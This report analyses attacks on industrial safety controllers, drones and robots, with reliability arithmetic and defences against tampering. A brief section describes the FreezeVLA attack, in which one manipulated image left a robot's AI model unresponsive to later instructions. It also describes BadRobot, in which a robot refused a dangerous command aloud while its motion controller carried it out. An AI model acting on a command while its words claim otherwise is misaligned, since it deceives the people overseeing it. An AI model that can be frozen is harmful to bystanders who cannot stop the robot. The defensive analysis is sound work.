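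In January 2025, DJI stopped enforcing most of its no-fly zones in the United States and began showing pilots a warning they can dismiss. It had already made a similar change in Europe. DJI argued that the operator is responsible for the flight, and US rules did not require manufacturers to build in geofences. Airports that relied on the geofence lost part of their protection through an ordinary software update. The manufacturer authorised the change, so it isn't tampering, but the effect on nearby aircraft is the same as if every owner had removed the limit.

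Outsiders can defeat a geofence without altering the drone's software. Bulusu describes how false satellite signals mislead a drone's navigation. A drone near a runway will not turn back if its navigation places it ten kilometres away. Attackers can also bring a drone down with sound. In an experiment called RockDrone, sound at the right pitch made a tiny gyroscope vibrate, and the resulting false readings destabilised the aircraft, which cannot land safely in that condition.

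### Humanoids and robots run by AI models

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese maker Unitree. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of the robot's computer through its Wi-Fi setup function. All units shared the same secret keys, so opening up one robot exposed the whole fleet. The flaw also affected two other humanoids and two four-legged models. The researchers told Unitree before publishing.

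The researchers did not test a stop function. Someone who controls the humanoid robot's computer can presumably make the robot walk or swing its arms. Whether a bystander could still halt it depends on whether the emergency stop runs through the same computer or cuts the power separately. Cutting the power is also risky, because a humanoid that loses its motors while standing will fall.

The paper's overall verdict is hard to reconcile with its main finding, that the keys are built into every unit. It calls the G1's security the most mature its authors have seen in a commercial robot, and its comparison table lists the G1 as having no built-in secrets. The paper also recommends defences based on an AI tool developed by Alias Robotics, the first author's company. None of this undermines the Bluetooth finding, but the comparison with other robots deserves little weight.

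The 2026 evidence comes mainly from vendors. In The Robot Report, VicOne describes a demonstration in which three wireless exploits cause "uncontrolled robot behavior" within 60 seconds. VicOne does not name the robot or say whether its emergency stop still worked. The article also describes the Unitree flaw as capable of spreading from robot to robot. If so, one person near one machine could affect every unit in a building, whereas someone attacking the MiR safety PLC has to reach each robot's internal network.

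Some newer robots use a single AI model to interpret camera images, understand spoken instructions and choose movements. According to The Robot Report, a study called FreezeVLA found that one manipulated image could leave such a model unresponsive to later instructions, presumably including an instruction to stop. In another study, BadRobot, a robot sometimes refused a dangerous command aloud while its motion controller carried it out, so a model's refusal is not a stop function.

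### From the laboratory to real incidents

In August 2017, IOActive's researchers told Dark Reading that they had no evidence of any real-world robot hack. In 2024, however, owners of Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several US cities reported that intruders had steered the machines and shouted abuse through their speakers. The intruders did not need to disable a stop, and a vacuum cleaner can do little harm by driving into someone.

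There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker defeating a mobile robot's protective stop to hurt someone. The confirmed malicious cases come from fixed plants. Besides the attacks on refineries, water systems and power grids, Quarta and colleagues mention a 2014 attack on a German steel mill that left staff unable to shut down a blast furnace.

Drone owners have removed geofences outside of tests, without meaning to hurt anyone. The remote attack on the Jeep's brakes was carried out only as a demonstration.

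The lack of a confirmed case of tampering with a warehouse robot is only mildly reassuring, because after a collision a company will look for a dirty scanner or a careless worker and would have little reason to suspect a manipulated safety program.

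## How much risk reduction survives an attack?

Engineers decide how reliable a stop function must be by calculating the chance that it will fail by accident. That calculation leaves out the attacks described so far, but the same arithmetic can show how much they matter and which protection would still work.

### The chance that a stop fails when needed

A shut-off valve that has rusted open looks the same as a working one until someone tests it or it has to close. Engineers call such a fault a dangerous undetected failure and estimate its rate, λ, from experience with similar parts.

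Suppose staff test the valve at a fixed interval, τ, and repair whatever they find. Just after a test, the chance that the valve has failed is zero. After a time t it is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt as long as that product is small. The chance therefore rises in a nearly straight line from zero to λτ, and its average is half the final value:

average PFD = λτ ÷ 2

*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the example of a component with 2 dangerous undetected failures per million hours and a yearly test. A year has 8,760 hours, so the failure rate times the test interval (λτ) is 0.0175 and the average PFD is about 0.0088, which is in the SIL 2 band. On average, such a component provides no protection for 77 hours a year. It would pass about 56 yearly tests before failing one, but a plant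 with 25 of them would find a failure roughly every second year.

A complete stop function needs a sensor, a safety controller and a valve or switch, and their PFDs add together. If each part had a PFD of 0.0088, the whole function would have a PFD of about 0.026 and drop to SIL 1.

These figures are less exact than they look. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009) warn in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* that uncritical calculations can produce extremely good but unrealistic results. They treat a PFD as a basis for comparing designs rather than as the true value.

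### Two channels, one malicious change

A second channel that can stop the process on its own improves the PFD greatly if the two fail independently. Both must then have failed before the stop is lost, and the average PFD becomes (λτ)² ÷ 3. With the same component and yearly test, that is about 0.0001, or 86 times better than one channel. (The divisor is 3, not 4, because both channels are most likely to have failed towards the end of the interval.)

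Real channels also fail together, for example when a technician calibrates both sensors wrongly. Engineers allow for this with a factor, β, the share of failures that disable all channels at once. If β is 10 per cent, shared failures contribute 0.00088 and the total PFD is about 0.00096, only nine times lower than a single channel's. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example, where two of three channels must work, shared failures make up about 87 per cent of the PFD.

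If an attacker loads a malicious change into every channel, β is in effect 100 per cent, and the PFD is 1 until someone reverses the change. A third identical channel, like the third processor in the Saudi refinery's safety controllers, does not help if the same engineering workstation loads all three. An extra channel helps only if the attacker needs a different kind of access to change it.

An attack can affect more than the safety controller. O'Brien (2023) points out in *Securing Automated Safeguards from Cyberattacks* that a single attack can compromise several safeguards at once, such as control interlocks, alarms and safety functions.

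### A pressure vessel with and without a relief valve

Engineers in the process industries often use *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA) to decide whether a hazard has enough protection. They estimate how often an upset occurs, list the layers that could stop it from becoming an accident, and multiply the upset rate by each layer's chance of failure.

*Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity* (Marszal and McGlone, 2019) describes a vessel that separates liquid from high-pressure fuel gas. The control system regulates the pressure with a valve on the gas outlet. If the gas cannot leave fast enough, the pressure can burst the vessel and cause a fire or explosion.

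Take some round numbers for such a vessel. A surge in the gas supply occurs once every ten years, the control system fails to correct it 1 time in 10, and the SIS fails to shut off the supply 1 time in 100:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 burst vessel in 10,000 years

A spring-loaded relief valve that fails 1 time in 100 reduces this to once in a million years. This calculation works only if the surge comes from outside the control system, because a control system that caused the surge could not also count as protection against it. Kenexis, a process-safety consultancy, notes that IEC 61511 also bars engineers from assuming that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

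Now assume that once a century an intruder takes over both the control system and the SIS, raises the pressure and prevents either from responding, so the chance that both layers fail is 1. The attack adds one burst vessel every 100 years if there is no relief valve, and one every 10,000 years if there is one. Either way, it adds 100 times as much risk as all the accidental failures combined. A more reliable SIS would not reduce this added risk.

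The attack rate is an assumption, not a measurement, so it makes sense to vary it:

| Assumed rate of successful attacks | Burst vessels without a relief valve | Burst vessels with a relief valve |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 1,000 years |
| Once in 100 years | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 10,000 years |
| Once in 1,000 years | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| Once in 10,000 years | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
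| No attacks, accidental failures only | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |

Accidental failures are the larger risk to this vessel only if successful attacks happen less than once in 10,000 years. People who expect an attack every 50 years and people who expect one every 500 can therefore agree that attacks are the larger risk, but they will disagree about whether one relief valve is enough.

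### When the control system leads to the safety system

The vessel example assumes that an intruder always defeats both digital layers. Tantawy and colleagues' method, Cyber LOPA, replaces this assumption with probabilities. It covers direct attacks on each system and attacks that cross the data link between them in either direction.

Let B be the chance that a direct attack on the control system succeeds, and S the chance for a direct attack on the SIS. L is the chance that an intruder in the control system gets from there into the SIS, and M is the chance of the reverse. The chance of losing both systems to an attack is then:

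B·S + B·L + S·M − B·S·(L + M)

If the link is absent or perfectly secure, L and M are zero and only B·S remains, the product of two independent chances. The paper's case study uses 0.033 for B, 0.003 for S, 0.0426 for L and 0.2813 for M. With these values, the chance of losing both systems is about 0.0023, or 23 times the 0.0001 from B·S alone.

The same dependence determines how reliable the SIS has to be. In simplified notation, the main equation sets an upper limit on its PFD from physical failures:

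PFD ≤ (T − a·S − b·L·(1 − S)) ÷ ((1 − S)·(c − b·L))

T is the accident rate the company will tolerate. The constants a, b and c combine the rates of upsets and attacks with the chances that the other layers fail. The numerator is the tolerable rate minus the rate of accidents due to attacks on the SIS. The denominator is roughly the accident rate without a working SIS.

The case study concerns a simulated chemical reactor with an industrial control system at Qatar University. An overflow could kill two or more people, so T is 1 accident per million years. In the same unit, a is 149, b is 7.6 and c is 117. Tantawy and colleagues, too, assume one attack per century. They calculate how many times the SIS must reduce the risk:

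| Assumption about attacks | Required risk reduction |
|---|---|
| Attacks ignored | 113 times |
| Control system open to attack, SIS perfectly secure | 117 times |
| SIS open to attack, with S at 0.3 per cent and L at 4.26 per cent | 500 times |

In the last row, direct attacks on the SIS use up 0.45 of the one tolerable accident per million years and attacks through the control system 0.32, leaving 0.23 for physical failures. Dividing this by the 116 accidents per million years that the SIS has to prevent gives a PFD of 0.002, or a risk reduction of 500.

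Both 113 and 500 fall in the SIL 2 band, so a purchase order that specifies only "SIL 2" would not distinguish between them. Under the same attack assumptions, a SIS built for 113 would allow about 1.8 overflows per million years, which is less than twice the target, but making up that shortfall through reliability alone takes more than four times the risk reduction. If S exceeds about 0.67 per cent, direct attacks alone use up the whole tolerable rate, so no SIS can meet the target, however reliable its parts.

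The equation is also very sensitive to numbers that nobody can measure precisely. Tantawy and colleagues find that raising S by a tenth of a percentage point increases the required risk reduction by about 15 per cent when the attack probabilities are low, and by 80 per cent or more near the limit. The effect is larger still at their chosen design point, where raising S from 0.3 to 0.4 per cent, with L unchanged, increases the requirement from 500 to nearly 1,400, which falls in the SIL 3 range.

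Tantawy and colleagues derived the control system's figures from penetration tests and a public vulnerability database, but assumed a reasonable value for S. They describe the case study as an illustration and acknowledge that researchers have no agreed data for such probabilities. Their work is strong evidence that a link between the two systems invalidates the usual multiplication, but it offers little support for any particular figure, including 500.

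### Can anyone estimate an attack rate?

Many security specialists would reject the once-a-century assumption altogether. A valve behaves the same whatever equipment a competitor's plant installs, but attackers choose their targets, learn from each other and respond to politics, so a decade with few attacks is weak evidence about the next year.

*Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (2024), a paper hosted by the US weapons laboratory Sandia, refers to the "well-known difficulties" of characterising the likelihood of attack. It proposes using a margin of safety instead, something like the difficulty of the attack, but acknowledges that nobody yet has a workable version of that measure.

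Tantawy and colleagues accept part of the objection. They consider it impossible to estimate accurately how often outsiders around the world will attack. For insiders, they suggest starting from the number of employees with access and their working hours. That would show how many people have the opportunity to tamper with the system, but it wouldn't measure their motivation.

Attacks can be ranked without a yearly rate. Wen (2023), in *Vulnerability Assessment of Industrial Control System with an Improved CVSS*, scored 30 attack scenarios on a chemical reactor by severity and relative ease. Engineering workstations had the highest average risk, at 3.02, compared with 0.50 for the SIS, largely because Wen rated them easier to attack. Such a ranking can help a site decide what to secure first, but it cannot be used to estimate how often the vessel will burst, because a relative score has no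 unit of time to combine with a rate such as "one surge every ten years".

The objection rules out relying on a single attack rate, but a range of rates can still support a decision. For the vessel, attacks outweigh accidents at any attack rate above once in 10,000 years. The reactor's required risk reduction changes with the assumed attack rate, so a designer who quoted it without a range would mislead the client.

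### Assuming that the attacker succeeds

Consequence-driven methods leave the attack rate out of the decision. Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering* describes one that starts by assuming a skilled and determined adversary can and will penetrate the network. Analysts identify the events that would do the most damage, work out how someone could cause them through the plant's computers, and change the plant so that the sabotage fails. The laboratory's *Tier 1 Engagement Expectations* (2021) promises specific engineering solutions, "not just cyber controls".

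The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since some intruders fail, including the one at the Monterrey water utility who never got past a login page. But it forces engineers to consider what would still protect people if every password and firewall had failed.

Marszal and McGlone apply the same idea to the hazard studies that process plants already carry out. In such a study, a team lists what could go wrong in each part of the plant, what would cause it, how bad it would be and what would prevent it. A security review then takes each scenario in turn:

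1. Could someone bring about the cause through the control system? If not, the team moves on.
2. Could someone defeat every safeguard in the same way? If even one safeguard is out of reach, the team moves on.
3. If the cause and all the safeguards are exposed, how severe is the outcome? For a severe one, the team adds a physical safeguard or sets an IEC 62443 security level that the controls must meet.

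The pressure vessel in the example passes because an intruder could close the outlet valve and suppress the operators' alarm, but could not use a computer to hold a spring-loaded relief valve shut.

A runaway reaction is harder to protect against. Marszal's *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants* describes a reactor that stays within its temperature limit only while cool hydrogen flows in between layers of catalyst. If an intruder stops the flow, the reaction heats up, runs faster and produces still more heat, until the vessel or its pipes fail. All three safeguards, two alarms and an automatic shutdown, depend on computers, and a relief valve would not prevent the runaway.

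In the example, the plant needs security level 2 if the resulting fire might kill one person, and it can reach that level with familiar measures. If a toxic cloud might kill several people outside the site, it needs level 4, which few plants could achieve without expensive changes. For that case, Marszal recommends a duplicate shutdown circuit without software. A second temperature sensor feeds a simple relay, which cuts power to the shut-off valve when the reactor gets too hot.

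The method is practical because it reuses work the plant has already done and relies on questions that process engineers can answer. ISA, the automation engineers' society that published the book, included a similar search for fully exposed scenarios in a 2017 technical report on safety systems.

However, Marszal and McGlone overstate its protection. They write that in a plant designed this way, a trained attacker with full access to every terminal could shut down the process but could not do "any physical damage". A relief valve that fails 1 time in 100 would still let about 1 attack in 100 burst the vessel. At one attack per century, that is one burst vessel every 10,000 years, a hundred times the tolerable rate in the reactor study. The vessel still passes the security review because the review only checks whether a physical safeguard exists, not how reliable it is.

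An intruder may also create conditions that the hazard study did not cover. Engineers size a relief valve for particular upsets, and someone who opens several supply valves at once might exceed its capacity. Both authors work for Kenexis, which sells these reviews, so their confidence needs an independent check. A sensible check would run the LOPA calculation for each physical safeguard the review relies on, assuming that both digital layers fail.

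### How long a change stays hidden

The test interval affects tampering much as it affects rust. An unauthorised change could happen on any day between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval before a test finds it. That is six months with a yearly test, or twelve hours if staff or a computer compare the safety program with an approved copy every day.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, give average unavailability as the failure rate multiplied by the mean time a system stays failed. The same sum works for tampering. Suppose someone disables a stop once a century:

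| Check that finds the change | Average time the stop is disabled | Addition to the PFD |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly test | 6 months | 0.005 |
| Daily comparison | 12 hours | 0.000014 |

If the yearly test is the only check, tampering raises the single-channel stop's PFD from 0.0088 to about 0.0138, which lowers it from SIL 2 to SIL 1. With a daily comparison, the increase is too small to matter. The attack rate is again an assumption, but whatever the rate, the increase is 365 times larger with the yearly test than with the daily comparison.

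A yearly test may miss the change. Lundteigen (2007) describes "test independent failures", which a functional test cannot reveal and which appear only when the plant actually needs to stop. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, say that assuming tests reveal every hidden failure is overly optimistic for many applications, because creating a real upset for a test is often impractical or dangerous.

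A moved threshold can go undetected in the same way, for example if a technician tests the shutdown with a signal far above both the correct limit and the altered one. If each yearly test has an even chance of catching the change, it will last a year and a half on average, instead of six months. If the test can never catch it, the change will last until someone compares the settings or the vessel reaches the altered limit.

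The calculation also assumes that the dangerous upset happens at a random time. This is reasonable for a forgotten bypass, or for a limit that an insider has raised and left in place, but not for the once-a-century attack on the vessel, in which the intruder causes the upset. If the intruder needs only an hour between changing the safety program and raising the pressure, a daily comparison has about a 1 in 24 chance of falling within that hour.

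## How can unauthorised changes to safety logic be prevented and found?

Safety logic sometimes has to change. Suppose a chemical plant starts making a product that foams, and an engineer wants the safety controller to close the reactor's feed valve when the vessel is 85 per cent full instead of 90. The engineer edits the program on an engineering workstation, a colleague approves the edit, the workstation sends the new program to the controller over the network, and the controller starts running it.

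An attacker who wants to raise the limit to 100 per cent can use the same path. The attackers in the 2026 campaign against US controllers used it with the manufacturers' programming software. Each defence along the path has to allow the engineer's change and block the attacker's, which is hardest when the two changes look alike.

### The workstation and the login

A *dedicated engineering workstation* is used only to program the safety controllers. It has no email, web browser or link to the office network, which closes the usual routes for malware. *New TRITON ICS Malware is Bold and Important*, by Nozomi Networks, which sells industrial monitoring, advises against connecting such a workstation to any second network. The Saudi refinery had connected its workstation to one.

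This defence works only if nobody carries malware in by hand. In an alert to owners of Triconex controllers, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote that a laptop that has connected to any other network must not join the safety network until someone has cleaned it. This rule is hard to enforce with contractors, who may take their laptops to a different customer every week. A plant can avoid the problem by keeping its own laptop for contractors to use.

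Strong authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a guessed or stolen password is not enough to log in. Some controllers do not support this, and the FBI, CISA and other US agencies advise owners to put them behind a gateway that can require the second proof and block repeated password guesses. The gateway protects only the connections that pass through it, so an attacker could still get in through a forgotten modem that bypasses it. In one reported case from the 2026 campaign, the attackers had installed remote-access software on the victim's modems.

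The easiest way to defeat authentication is to use a default password that was never changed. The attacks on Polish wind and solar farms in December 2025 allow a rough comparison, because only some of the operator displays still had their default passwords. According to CERT Polska, the attackers logged in to displays with default passwords and destroyed their data. Where the password was different, they tried to guess it, failed and left the display undamaged.

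Installers often set these passwords, and according to CERT Polska, the industry commonly reuses the same accounts and passwords at many sites, so one leaked password can give access to all of them. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, published by Manufacturing Business Technology, reports that CISA and the US Department of Energy advise owners to require their installers and suppliers to change default passwords. At one wind farm, however, attackers logged in to a mobile-network router even though the installer had changed its password, and CERT Polska could not establish how.

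### Approval by a second person

After the engineer edits the limit, a colleague checks it. This blocks a lone insider and catches honest mistakes, such as entering 58 per cent instead of 85. It works only if the colleague has the time and knowledge to object. In an urgent night-time repair, the colleague may sign the form without checking the change, or the engineer may borrow the colleague's login to approve it.

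Approval also works only if the colleague sees the program that the controller will receive. Malware on the workstation could display the approved version and send a different one. To guard against this, the colleague can copy the approved file to a separate computer and calculate its *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reproduce with a different file. (The checksum that IOActive preserved on the Universal Robots arms offered no such protection.) After the program is loaded, someone uses the separate computer to read it back from the controller and check that its hash matches.

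### The route to the controller

The approved program is now sent over a network. Taking controllers off the internet would have kept out the attackers in the 2026 campaign, but owners must know about every connection to do this, including those that maintenance firms have added. The FBI, CISA and other US agencies ask owners to speak directly to their service providers, because some providers depend on an internet link for their work and may not know about the threat.

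Remote sites such as pumping stations often have no cable connection and use a mobile network instead. In July 2026, the agencies listed several ways to isolate such links, including a private access point name (APN), a mobile data network reserved for one organisation's devices. Seventeen days later, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that attackers had used a private APN to get from a wind farm into a heating plant.

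The attack worked because any device on that private network could connect to any other. CERT Polska surveyed organisations that use such networks and found this set-up common in Poland. It recommends that mobile operators' customers block connections between devices. If a plant cannot check the configuration itself, CERT Polska recommends that it treat the private network as no safer than the internet. A private APN is still better than a public internet address, but the plant needs its own firewall where the link enters.

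Inside the plant, *segmentation* divides the network into zones and restricts the traffic between them. It stops an intruder on an office computer from reaching the safety controllers, provided the device that separates the zones is secure. Many of the Polish farms had these zones, but the attackers had administrator rights on the firewall that enforced them. At the heating plant, the attackers tried on two days to get into the firewall and failed, but they did not need it because they had entered through a controller behind it.

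A *one-way link* is harder to subvert because its hardware can carry data in only one direction, for example with a light source at one end of a fibre and only a light detector at the other. Data can only leave the safety zone, so the engineer in the example has to walk to a workstation inside it to load a program. The protection is lost if someone installs a second, two-way connection to avoid the walk.

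### Signed programs and firmware

A controller can also refuse any program that lacks a valid *digital signature*. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code that depends on the whole program file, and the controller checks the code with a matching public key. Changing even one limit in the file makes the signature invalid. Someone who reaches the controller without the secret key therefore cannot load an altered program, as long as the check works and the key stays secret.

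The attackers in Poland used default accounts to load corrupted firmware onto Hitachi remote terminal units, which then restarted endlessly. These units relay commands and are not safety controllers, but firmware signature checks protect both. Hitachi had added a signature check in an earlier firmware version and left it to owners to activate. CERT Polska found four firmware versions at the farms. Only the newest included the check, and it was switched off on every unit running that version. Even if it had been on, the attackers might have bypassed it through a known flaw, which a later version fixed.

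According to SecurityWeek, Hitachi Energy blamed "insufficient cyber-hygiene" around its devices, including default passwords, disabled security features and outdated firmware. It is right about the passwords, but Hitachi itself shipped the signature check switched off and with a flaw. The FBI, CISA and other US agencies hold manufacturers ultimately responsible for making products secure by default, and ask them not to charge extra for basic security features.

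Keys can also leak. Stuxnet used stolen certificates to make its files look as if a legitimate company had signed them (Ahmed and Zhou, 2020, *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security*). A leak is especially dangerous when a key protects a whole product line, like the secret keys that every Unitree humanoid shared. Anyone who has such a key can sign for every unit, and the manufacturer has to update all of them to revoke it.

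CISA's *HatMan* (2019) reports that newer Triconex controllers require signed programs, but that the signing certificates are stored on the programming workstation. An attacker who controls that workstation could sign a malicious change without having to steal the key, and the controller would accept it. CISA calls this signing requirement a stop-gap at best. Storing the key on a separate device held by the person who approves changes would be stronger, because the attacker would then have to deceive that person as well.

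### Secure boot and old versions

Firmware needs its own protection because it carries out every other check on the controller. With *secure boot*, a small piece of code in read-only memory checks the firmware's signature each time the device is switched on or restarted, and blocks startup if the signature is wrong. This prevents an attacker from permanently installing altered firmware.

Secure boot alone would still accept an old software version, since the manufacturer signed that too. An attacker could reinstall a version with a known flaw and exploit it. *Rollback protection* prevents this by storing the lowest acceptable version number in a counter that can only increase. It also prevents the owner from going back, which is awkward if an update causes trouble in a plant that validated its safety system with the previous version.

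Secure boot checks only what the device loads when it starts, so it would not have stopped TRITON's change to the working memory. A safety controller may run for years between restarts. An attacker can also use the check to cause a false stop by corrupting the firmware, so that the controller will not start after it next loses power.

### The mode switch

To load new logic, someone at the controller turns the mode switch to program, then back to run once the logic has loaded. In the run position, the controller rejects new programs, even those with a valid signature. Some controllers have only a software switch protected by a password, and an attacker who learns the password can change the mode remotely.

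Kfir, the technology chief of the security vendor Radiflow, writes that operators often leave the key switch in program mode so that engineers can make changes without walking to the controller. On some models, a third position called remote also allows changes over the network, and the agencies advise using it only during an update. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends removing the key and locking it away, which means someone must fetch it before each change. The switch no longer prevents changes once malware has altered the controller's firmware, as TRITON did.

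In July 2026, the FBI, CISA and other US agencies warned that turning a controller's key to run locks in whatever program it holds at that moment. If an attacker has already disabled the shutdown, this preserves the attacker's version and may convince staff that the controller is safe. Staff should check the program before turning the key.

In their one-page summary, the agencies tell owners of Rockwell controllers to put the switch in run, but they include the instruction to check the program only in the detailed measures. A safer sequence is to disconnect the controller from outside networks, compare its program with a trusted copy, correct any differences and then turn the key to run. Disconnecting first keeps an attacker out during the comparison.

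### When the workstation is compromised

Several of the barriers on this path depend on the engineering workstation, so they are not independent layers. The table shows what protection remains if an intruder controls that computer.

| Barrier | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|
| Removal from the internet | No, if the intruder is already inside |
| Segmentation | No, because the workstation has permission to reach the controllers |
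| Login with a second proof of identity | No, once the engineer has logged in |
| Signing key stored on the workstation | No |
| Signing key held by the approver | Yes, unless the approver signs the wrong file |
| Fingerprint check on a separate computer | Yes, as long as the controller reports its program truthfully |
| Secure boot | Yes for unsigned firmware, no for signed safety logic |
| Mode switch in run | Yes, until the engineer next turns it |

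Adding another password to the workstation therefore gives less protection than one might expect. The barriers that still work if the workstation is compromised involve a second person, a second computer or a physical action. Even these can fail during an authorised change, when the key switch is in program mode and everyone expects new logic, so a plant also needs ways to find a bad change afterwards.

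### Comparing the running program with a trusted copy

The most direct check is to read the program out of the controller and compare it with an approved copy. This can reveal a disabled shutdown function months before the plant needs it, and the earlier calculation shows how much a daily comparison improves on a yearly test.

The FBI, CISA and other US agencies recommend checking for changes with both the manufacturer's integrity tools and a visual comparison. They tell owners to include reusable blocks of code and the settings that assign inputs and outputs in these checks. These settings are easy to overlook. If someone assigns the reactor's level input to a spare terminal that always reads 40 per cent, the shutdown logic will never close the feed valve, even though its code is unchanged.

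The trusted copy has to be offline, or an intruder can alter it to match the changed logic. Someone also has to update it after every approved change. If the copy still contains the old limit of 90 per cent, the comparison raises an alarm every day, and staff learn to ignore it. Updating the copy automatically from the controller is worse, because the next update would make the attacker's version the reference.

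A comparison also relies on the controller to report its own contents accurately, which it may not do if its firmware has been altered. According to CISA, the TRITON malware altered the firmware and then overwrote the program it had used to get in with one that did nothing. Comparing only the safety program would have revealed at most this harmless leftover, not the altered firmware.

Firmware therefore needs a check too. The NSA and its partner agencies tell owners of Siemens controllers to compare firmware versions with a trusted backup. A check of version numbers would have exposed the corrupted firmware in Poland, which had a version number that none of the farms used, but a more careful attacker would have used the expected number and passed the check.

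### Making the controller prove what it runs

*Remote attestation* checks a controller's code without relying on reports from firmware that may have been altered. A separate computer sends the controller a fresh random number. A protected part of the controller's hardware, which the ordinary firmware cannot alter, measures the code in memory and signs the result together with the random number. The separate computer then compares the measurement with the expected one. The random number prevents the controller from replaying a valid answer recorded before the attack.

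Hardware is the main difficulty. Adepu, Brasser and colleagues (2018) note in *Control Behavior Integrity for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* that C-FLAT, a method that attests the exact sequence of steps a program has taken, cannot run on existing devices without the necessary security extensions. Monitoring software on the controller itself is easier to add, but an intruder who controls the operating system can switch it off. Attestation also has to cover the settings, since a threshold can be changed without changing the code.

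Help from the manufacturer may be the practical alternative for owners of existing safety controllers. After the TRITON attack, Schneider Electric analysed data from customers' Tricon controllers and reported whether each one contained the malware. According to a copy of the US advisory in the GCVE vulnerability database, customers needed a support contract to use this service from February 2019 onwards. A plant without one was less likely to find out whether its shutdown system was infected.

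### Alerts on downloads and mode changes

Loading a program onto a controller creates network traffic that monitoring equipment can detect and flag. Useful triggers for an alert are a change of controller mode, a download, and a connection from any computer other than the engineering workstation. Staff can then check for a matching work order, as the NSA and its partners recommend for configuration changes.

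Such an alert would have warned the Polish heating plant four days before attackers stopped its turbine. CERT Polska found that they scanned the plant's network on Sunday 21 December and connected to three PLCs on Christmas Day. They made those connections through a controller that had no reason to program other controllers. The alert would have helped only if someone had been there that day to act on it.

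A Tricon accepts some program changes while its application keeps running, so an attacker can add code without causing a pause that operators would notice. Alerts also do little to expose a malicious download made from the real workstation during approved maintenance, because the download matches the work order. Only a comparison of the program's contents would reveal the difference.

### Checking readings against physics

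Water that flows into a tank has to raise the level, whatever the display shows. *Physics-based detection* uses such relationships to predict each reading and raises an alarm when the real one differs too much. For a tank, the prediction is:

predicted level = last level + (inflow − outflow) × a constant for the size of the tank

Adepu and colleagues built SCADMAN, which combines the programs of all the PLCs in a plant into one. It runs the combined program on a separate computer alongside a model of the process. At each step, it checks whether the sensor readings fit the model, then whether the original programs could have given the PLCs' commands for those readings.

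The evaluation of SCADMAN used seven days of data from a working six-stage water treatment plant built for research, which has six PLCs and treats about 19 litres a minute. The data included 36 attacks. SCADMAN detected all of them, as well as attacks that replayed recorded readings to the operator display as Stuxnet did. Its false-alarm rate was 0.36 per cent. If that rate applies to each of the 496,800 records, SCADMAN would raise about 1,800 false alarms in a week, or one every five or six minutes.

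Most plants could not tolerate these false alarms, which arose when a reading was close to a switching point and the model started a pump slightly before or after the real PLC did. In doubtful cases, Adepu and colleagues ran the program three times, with the reading as measured, slightly higher and slightly lower, and accepted any command that at least one run produced. With a tolerance of 5 millimetres in the tank level, this removed every false alarm without modifying the PLCs.

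The result is strong for that plant and week, but it is a weaker guide to other plants and periods. Different researchers recorded the attack data, but they modelled the attacks on earlier work by Adepu. One week on a small, well-understood plant is also a poor basis for predicting false alarms over a year in a refinery, where pumps wear, feedstock changes and some flows have no meter.

### What an attacker who knows the model can do

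An attacker who knows the prediction and the tolerance can stay inside it. Ahmed and Zhou show this in one line. If the detector raises an alarm when the difference between the reading and the prediction exceeds a threshold τ, the attacker reports:

false reading = prediction + τ

The difference then equals τ but never exceeds it, so there is no alarm. They conclude that, in theory, an attacker can do this to any threshold-based detector.

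Small errors can also add up, because SCADMAN uses each accepted reading as the starting point for the next prediction. Suppose an intruder makes the reported level fall 4 millimetres further behind the true level at each step, just inside the 5-millimetre tolerance. After 100 steps, the reading is 40 centimetres too low. Adepu and colleagues expect the plant's own safety limits to catch such a slow attack. This works if those limits use a correct reading, but a high-level cut-off that receives the same false reading will act only when the true level is 40 centimetres above the limit. A detector that adds up successive deviations would detect a steady drift sooner, limiting how far the attacker could shift the reading.

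SCADMAN also needs at least one uncompromised PLC whose readings depend on the compromised ones. It can't protect a pumping station that runs on a single PLC, because the attacker controls every reading SCADMAN would check. Adepu and colleagues suggest taking the readings from the plant's historian, but the intruders at the Saudi refinery used that kind of server on their way to the safety controllers.

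Ahmed and Zhou's method, NoiSense, does not depend on how many devices the attacker controls. It learns to recognise each sensor by the slight random noise that comes from its manufacture, so an attacker forging a reading would have to imitate the noise as well as the value. In their tests, it identified sensors with 90 to 97 per cent accuracy. NoiSense needs a series of readings to give a result, which may be too slow for a fast hazard, and it does not cover valves or pumps. Bulusu adds that attackers have already made disturbances that look statistically like ordinary noise.

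A larger problem is that none of these refinements reveals a disabled stop function before it is needed. If someone has disabled the reactor's shutdown, the level still rises and falls normally and every reading fits the model, because the missing valve command is not yet due. SCADMAN would detect the change only when the vessel reached 85 per cent and the valve stayed open. An operator might then have seconds or minutes to act. Physics-based detection is valuable against false readings and hostile commands, but it cannot replace comparing the program with a trusted copy.

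### A reading the attacker does not control

A gauge that bypasses the compromised controller can expose false readings without any model. On the reactor, the gauge could be a second level sensor wired to its own display in the control room.

Two displays that get their values from the same PLC are not independent, even if different companies made them. The safety system's measurements, sent out through a one-way link, are a better second source unless the intruder has also reached the safety controller. Someone has to compare the two values regularly. If they differ, staff should not assume that the second sensor is broken just because the main display looks normal.

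### Stop, or keep running?

Suppose the daily comparison shows that someone has raised the reactor's limit to 100 per cent. The plant is running normally, and the staff have to decide what to do in the next few minutes.

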